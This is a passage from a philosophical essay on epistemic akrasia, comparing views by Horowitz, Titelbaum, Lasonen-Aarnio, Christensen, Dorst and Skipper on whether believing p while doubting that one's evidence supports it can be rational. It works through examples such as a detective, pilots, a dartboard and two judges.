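One bridge principle between the two levels forbids believing p while believing that one's evidence does not support p. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* distinguishes this from a principle that forbids believing p while believing that the process behind this belief is unreliable. A belief can violate the second principle without violating the first. Suppose a doctor knows that a drug makes her miss symptoms but leaves her reasoning intact. She has reason to doubt her diagnosis, but no reason to doubt that the symptoms she noticed support it.

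The enkratic requirement forbids a combination of beliefs without specifying which one to give up. An agent that has never formed an opinion about its evidence doesn't violate it.

### The detective who must have been lucky

In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2014), Sophie Horowitz defends the requirement with the example of Sam, a detective looking for a jewel thief. Sam knows that his evidence strongly supports one suspect's guilt, and after a night of work he correctly concludes that it points to Lucy. His partner Alex then reminds him that his late-night reasoning is usually sloppy, and that in nine of the last ten cases he was wrong about what the evidence supported. Sam trusts her. If he follows the level-splitters, he stays confident that Lucy did it but comes to believe that his evidence probably points to someone else.

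Horowitz asks what Sam should make of his own position. He could reason like this:

1. Lucy is the thief.
2. My evidence points to someone else.
3. So my evidence is misleading, because it points to an innocent person.
4. I also misread it, because I thought it pointed to Lucy.
5. So I reached the truth only because my mistake happened to cancel out the misleading evidence.

This would be remarkable luck, and Sam's only reason to believe in it is the conclusion whose basis he doubts. After ten such cases, he could count ten thieves correctly identified and decide that Alex was wrong to worry about his late-night reasoning, even though he would have checked his verdicts only against themselves.

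His bets would be strange too. If he is 95 per cent confident that Lucy did it, he should be willing to risk 90 coins on her guilt to win 10. But if someone asked him why, he would have to admit that his evidence probably doesn't support her guilt. He should also be willing to bet that a well-rested colleague who reads the same file will name someone else.

These results show that something is wrong with Sam's combination of beliefs, but not that he should keep his view of Lucy and dismiss the warning. Sam could avoid the problem Horowitz describes just as well by becoming unsure about Lucy.

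### Mistakes about rationality

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Michael Titelbaum defends the requirement that the two levels agree, and argues that it has a surprising consequence, which is that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality. People can usually be rational but wrong when their evidence misleads them, but Titelbaum denies that this can happen with beliefs about what rationality requires.

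He evaluates all of a person's beliefs and intentions together, and calls this her overall state. Rationality requires a belief if every rationally flawless state in her situation contains it, and permits a belief if at least one does. The core of the argument can be put in terms of Aisha:

1. Suppose rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel. Then every flawless state contains this belief.
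2. Suppose rationality also permits her to believe that this belief is irrational. Then some flawless state contains that second belief.
3. By line 1, this state also contains the belief that she has enough fuel.
4. So a flawless state is akratic.
5. But akrasia is a rational flaw, so no flawless state is akratic.

The two suppositions therefore can't both be true. If rationality requires a belief, it can't permit someone to believe that this belief is irrational.

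Titelbaum argues that a rule about how beliefs fit together can also dictate particular beliefs. This answers a possible objection that rationality concerns only how beliefs fit together. A person should be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that entails it. For example, it would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Since every statement entails every logical truth, she should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

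His thesis covers only truths that a person could work out by thought alone. If she misreads a rule of rationality written on a napkin, and so wrongly believes that the napkin states a requirement, her mistake may be about the handwriting rather than about rationality.

Titelbaum concludes that when two equally able people share their evidence and disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should keep their view. By similar reasoning, Aisha should ignore the oxygen warning. But the argument above doesn't establish this, because its premise is that rationality requires her to be confident. If the warning changes what rationality requires, she can satisfy the enkratic requirement by becoming unsure about both the fuel and her calculation.

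Daniel Greco argues in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014) that calling akrasia always irrational amounts to saying that nobody can have a justified false belief about what she ought to believe. But people seem able to have justified false beliefs about anything else. Suppose a student learns a mistaken rule of statistical inference from a respected textbook. It is hard to see why trusting the book would be irrational if it would be rational to trust an equally respected book that is wrong about geology.

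### Evidence that misleads about itself

Level-splitters, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson, Allen Coates and Timothy Williamson, accept that evidence can be misleading about what it supports. A person's evidence can then support both p and the claim that her evidence doesn't support p. If rationality consists in believing what one's evidence supports, she should believe both.

*Rational Epistemic Akrasia* (Coates, 2012) uses the example of Watson, who is learning to be a detective under Sherlock Holmes. Watson correctly infers from his evidence that a suspect is guilty, but Holmes tells him that the inference is poor. Holmes is usually right about inferences, so Watson now has good evidence that his original evidence doesn't support his conclusion. But Holmes has said nothing about whether the suspect is guilty.

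Ye sets out similar reasoning about a detective who learns that a drug makes him judge murder cases as if by tossing a coin:

1. The fingerprints and testimony support the conclusion that Jack is the murderer.
2. The news about the drug isn't evidence that Jack is innocent.
3. It also doesn't change how well Jack's guilt explains the fingerprints and testimony.
4. So all the evidence together still supports Jack's guilt.
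5. The same evidence also supports the claim that the detective's judgement is unreliable.

If he believes everything his evidence supports, he will believe both that Jack is guilty and that he reached this conclusion by a process no more reliable than tossing a coin.

The step to line 4 is easiest to defend when the evidence entails the conclusion, as it did in the pilot Amelia's puzzle about birthdays. The premises entail the conclusion whatever she learns about her oxygen. If rationality requires her to believe what her evidence entails, it seems to require her to believe the conclusion even when caution would require her to doubt it.

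In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), Lasonen-Aarnio considers ways to avoid this conflict. One is to add an exception to the rule, so that it becomes "believe what your evidence entails unless you may be impaired". But someone could also have evidence that she applies the new rule badly, and would then need a further exception. A second rule for deciding between the first rule and its exceptions would be open to the same doubt. Either the series of rules never ends, or it ends with a rule that still holds when someone doubts her ability to apply it. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if such a rule is possible, the original rule could not be one.

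One reply doesn't require an endless series of rules. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, considers a model on which people treat their own judgements like thermometer readings. Carmen solves a puzzle like Amelia's, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20 per cent of the time. On this model, she should set aside her reasoning and ask how likely her answer is to be right, given that someone in her condition reached it, so her confidence should be about 0.8. The drug doesn't change whether the premises entail the answer, but it makes Carmen's judgement a less reliable guide to whether they do.

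This reply fits Aisha's case well. She has to judge what the figures support, so in practice she follows the rule "believe what I take the figures to support" rather than "believe what the figures support". Pilots who follow that rule at her altitude reach the wrong answer half the time.

But a rule that requires people to respond to doubts about their thinking can also require them to doubt the rule itself. Suppose a philosopher accepts the rule, then learns that equally able colleagues reject it. The rule then requires her to be less confident in it. If she therefore stops following it, she no longer has a reason to defer to her colleagues, so she accepts it again and the cycle repeats. Elga proposes exempting fundamental rules of this kind from such doubt. Christensen proposes that she keep following the rule even while she doubts it. She will then hold beliefs she suspects are irrational,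 so a defender of higher-order evidence may have to accept some akrasia after all.

### The dartboard

Horowitz herself accepts that akrasia can be rational in special cases. She imagines a large blank dartboard on which a magnetic dart can stick only at points an inch apart, each identified by its column and row. Wherever the dart lands, a viewer with good but imperfect eyesight can rule out every point except the true one and its four nearest neighbours, and she knows this about herself. For simplicity, suppose she has no reason to favour any of the five.

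The dart lands at (3, 3). Let Ring be the statement that it is at one of the four points next to (3, 3). Then:

1. She can't rule out (3, 3) or any of its four neighbours. Four of these five points make Ring true, so her credence in Ring should be 0.8.
2. If the dart were at (3, 2), she would be unable to rule out (3, 2), (2, 2), (4, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Only (3, 2) makes Ring true, so her evidence would support Ring to degree 0.2.
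3. The same holds for the other three points that make Ring true.
4. So she should be 80 per cent confident that her evidence supports Ring only to degree 0.2.

She is confident of Ring and also confident that her evidence counts against it. Yet she seems entirely reasonable, and unlike Sam she doesn't need to think she got lucky. She knows that her evidence strongly supports Ring only when the dart is at (3, 3), the one place where Ring is false. Horowitz calls her evidence about Ring "falsity-guiding". Sam has no reason to think that his evidence about thieves generally points away from the guilty person, so when he learns that it doesn't support Lucy's guilt, he should become less sure that she did it.

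The bets also differ. If the person with the dartboard bets on Ring and also bets that her evidence supports Ring weakly, she wins or loses both bets together, because among the five points she can't rule out, Ring is true exactly when her evidence supports it only to degree 0.2.

But she can't know both what her exact credence in Ring is and that it is rational. If she knew that her credence was 0.8 and that her evidence supported this credence, she could work out that the dart was at (3, 3) and that Ring was false.

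Horowitz adapted the case from Williamson's example of a clock with an unmarked face. Some philosophers reject both examples because they hold that a rational person can't be uncertain about what her evidence is or what it supports. This view would preserve the enkratic requirement, but people with ordinary eyesight would find its standard hard to meet.

Christensen later went further than Horowitz. *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that akrasia isn't irrational in itself, and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for another reason, which seems to be about accuracy. Some philosophers hold that what it is rational to believe depends partly on moral considerations. Suppose good but misleading arguments have persuaded a guest at a club of this view. Statistics make her 90 per cent confident that the man by the door is a waiter, but she thinks it would wrong him to assume so, and that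 it would therefore be more rational to be less confident. She has no reason to think that lower confidence would be more accurate, whereas Sam does, because a belief that rests on badly judged evidence is less likely to be true.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, also offer several families of counterexamples and object to treating them as isolated exceptions. Some akrasia may come from incomplete self-knowledge. The navigator who has never noticed that she assumes her chart is in metres might conclude from a report that nobody has good evidence for assuming this about old charts. Her two beliefs are then akratic, but she can't feel any tension between them until she notices the assumption.

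### Trust without exact agreement

A looser requirement might allow the dartboard case but still rule out Sam's. A natural version, stated in degrees of belief, is that a person's credence in q should equal the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be the rational one. If she thinks it equally likely that her evidence supports 60 per cent or 80 per cent confidence in q, she should be 70 per cent confident.

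But if she is certain that the rational credence is either 60 or 80 per cent, she is also certain that 70 per cent is irrational. The problem is general. Let A be a complete set of credences that she thinks might be the rational one. The strict principle behind the averaging rule, Rational Reflection, requires that if she supposes A to be rational, her credence in any statement be the one A gives it. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, sets out Elga's proof of what follows:

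1. Given that A is rational, her credence in q should be A's credence in q. (By Rational Reflection.)
2. Let q be the statement "A is rational".
3. Given that A is rational, her credence that A is rational is 1.
4. So A's own credence that A is rational is 1.

On this principle, any set of credences that might be rational must assign probability 1 to its own rationality, so it is never rational to doubt whether one is being rational.

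Dorst thinks this shows the principle is wrong, because disagreement often gives people good reason for such doubt. He imagines two judges who hear the same case, share all the relevant evidence and standards of reasoning, and have no other way of finding out the truth. Suppose one of them were certain what their shared evidence supported. Learning that her colleague Judy was less confident that the defendant was liable would give her no new information about the case, because Judy's opinion is relevant only as a sign of what that evidence supports. But she clearly shouldn't ignore Judy's opinion, so she shouldn't have been certain what the evidence supported.

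Elga's own repair requires a person who supposes that A is rational to adopt the credences A would have if it also learned that it was rational. Dorst objects that this allows too much. In his example, two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, are each 90 per cent confident that the other is the rational one. Suppose Sybil is in fact rational. Then it is rational to be 90 per cent confident that Phan is rational, as she is, but she is also 90 per cent confident that the rational credence is Phan's, which is only 10 per cent. Her opinions satisfy Elga's principle, but they seem as akratic as any could be.

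Dorst's alternative is to replace exact agreement with trust:

P(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here P stands for the credences that the person's evidence supports. If she learns that her evidence supports q to at least degree t, she should be at least that confident of q. Total Trust extends this idea from statements to all quantities.

This allows a moderate mismatch. One agent considered earlier had a credence of 0.8 in world a if a was actual and 0.2 if it wasn't. Suppose these are the credences its evidence supports. In world a, its credence in a is 0.8, but it expects its evidence to support a credence of only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which violates the averaging rule. But if it learned that its evidence supported a credence of at least 0.8 in a, it would know that a was actual, so it still trusts its evidence.

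The person with the dartboard doesn't trust her evidence about Ring. If she learned that it supported Ring at least to degree 0.8, she would know that the dart was at (3, 3), where Ring is false. Suppose she can win or lose one coin by betting on Ring. She is 0.8 confident of Ring, so she expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 coins by betting. If she instead agreed to bet only if her evidence made Ring more likely than not, she would bet only if the dart was at (3, 3). She gives that a probability of 0.2 and would lose one coin if it happened, so she would expect to lose 0.2 coins. She would therefore rather bet on Ring outright than let the bet depend on what her evidence supports.

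So Dorst's principle rules out this version of the dartboard along with Sybil's opinions. A defender of the principle has to deny either that evidence could work this way or that following such evidence would be rational. The conflict disappears if her eyesight favours the true point enough. Suppose the true point gets a probability of 0.6 and each neighbour gets 0.1. With the dart at (3, 3), her credence in Ring is 0.4, and she expects her evidence to support Ring to degree 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. She is still slightly akratic, but if she learned that her evidence supported Ring at least to degree 0.6, she would now be certain of Ring. The original case was so odd because her evidence didn't favour the true point over any of its neighbours.

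### Certainty about what to believe

Skipper defends the opposite answer, that a rational person is always certain how confident she should be. He argues that even slight doubt about this leads to akrasia. Suppose someone should be 80 per cent confident of q, and should also think there is a 10 per cent chance that 60 per cent is the right figure. She will then think, "I'm certainly not underconfident, but I may well be overconfident."

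This also counts against suspending judgement about one's own rationality. It sounds odd to say, "It will rain tomorrow, but I have no idea whether I should believe that." Suspending judgement means considering the question and leaving it open, which is different from never having asked it.

One objection is that certainty about what they should believe would make people dogmatic. If Aisha is certain that she should be confident about the fuel, it seems that she can dismiss the oxygen warning as misleading. Skipper avoids this by separating what her total evidence supports from what her first-order evidence supports. His example is Miss Modest, who has good first-order evidence that she is more intelligent than average. She thinks this evidence is equally likely to support 80 or 90 per cent confidence, so she is 85 per cent confident. Then she learns that most people overrate themselves.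 She now thinks her first-order evidence is equally likely to support 20 or 30 per cent confidence, so she lowers her confidence to 25 per cent.

At each stage she is certain that her credence is what all her evidence supports, because that credence already takes her doubts into account. She can still respond to the news because she was never certain what her first-order evidence supported. The same reply works against Dorst's example. The judge could be certain how confident she should be, all things considered, and still learn from Judy what the trial evidence supports.

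However, Miss Modest may also be unsure how to adjust for the news. She might read that people who learn about their biases tend to overcorrect, and then doubt her reading of that research. Skipper has to assume that these corrections approach a definite figure, and that her total evidence makes her certain of that figure. He calls this the Convergence Conjecture and says he can't defend it independently. The accountant's corrections in the discussion of Hume show that such a series can converge, but nothing guarantees that it will, or that a person could be certain of the result.

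His view also fits badly with the standard Bayesian account of learning. If Miss Modest once had only her first-order evidence, then by his principles she would have been certain what it supported. Standard Bayesian updating never removes a certainty, so she couldn't later come to doubt it. Skipper suggests that perhaps nobody ever has only first-order evidence.

### Incoherent, irrational or unlucky

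The arguments for and against agreement support different criticisms of an agent that acts while distrusting itself. One is that its beliefs are incoherent. Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, point out that "p, but my evidence doesn't support p" is not a contradiction, since both halves can be true. They then argue that an akratic person has contradictory beliefs anyway:

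1. To believe p on the basis of evidence, and not by a lucky leap, a person has to appreciate that the evidence supports p.
2. An adult who appreciates this also believes that the evidence supports p, at least in the sense that the belief would come to mind if someone asked.
3. An akratic person believes p on the basis of her evidence, but also believes that it doesn't support p.
4. So she believes both that her evidence supports p and that it doesn't.

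If Sam gives up the belief that his evidence supports Lucy's guilt, he removes the contradiction, but then he no longer believes in her guilt on the basis of that evidence. This is a good argument against someone who reasons as Grajner and Schmidt describe. But they limit it to adults who can think about their evidence, and allow that young children can believe things for good reasons without believing that their evidence is good. Like these children, the register agent needs no belief about what supports its conclusions. The argument also concerns outright belief, so it doesn't settle whether the person with the dartboard should have the credences she has.

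An agent can also be irrational without being incoherent. If Aisha dismisses the oxygen warning, she believes both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. These beliefs agree, so the enkratic requirement can't explain what is wrong with her. The charge of dogmatism can explain it, because she has treated herself as an exception to a statistic about pilots without any independent reason.

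Horowitz's objections to Sam also support this kind of criticism. Sam's beliefs about Lucy and about his evidence could both be true, but holding them together leads him to believe he was improbably lucky and to vouch for his own record. Grajner and Schmidt doubt that strange bets show a fault in the beliefs, because the bets are only a practical consequence of them. Titelbaum's argument can't show whether akrasia is incoherent or irrational in some other way, because it assumes that akrasia is irrational.

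Finally, an agent may be rational but unlucky in its evidence. If Aisha lowers her confidence to 0.5 when her brain is working perfectly, she becomes less accurate by taking a true and relevant warning seriously. Level-splitters would similarly say that Watson has responded correctly to everything he knows, and that the mismatch in his beliefs comes from Holmes's misleading remark. Daoust (2019) notes that some philosophers accept that responding to one's reasons can conflict with being coherent. On that view, Watson's beliefs could be incoherent even though he has good reasons for each.

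Lasonen-Aarnio allows that akratic people she considers rational may still be open to criticism for having a bad disposition. A pilot who ignores oxygen warnings may be right about her fuel today, but at Aisha's altitude the same habit would leave her wrong on half her flights. This matters especially for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it chooses its own habits when it does so. Even if every correct calculation justified the belief it led to, the agent would have good reason not to adopt the rule "trust my calculations whatever my altitude".

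None of these criticisms applies to the agent with the deduction engine, which has no evidence against its engine. The agent could respond to a record of the engine's mistakes only if its beliefs about the engine's reliability could affect its conclusions or its action rule.
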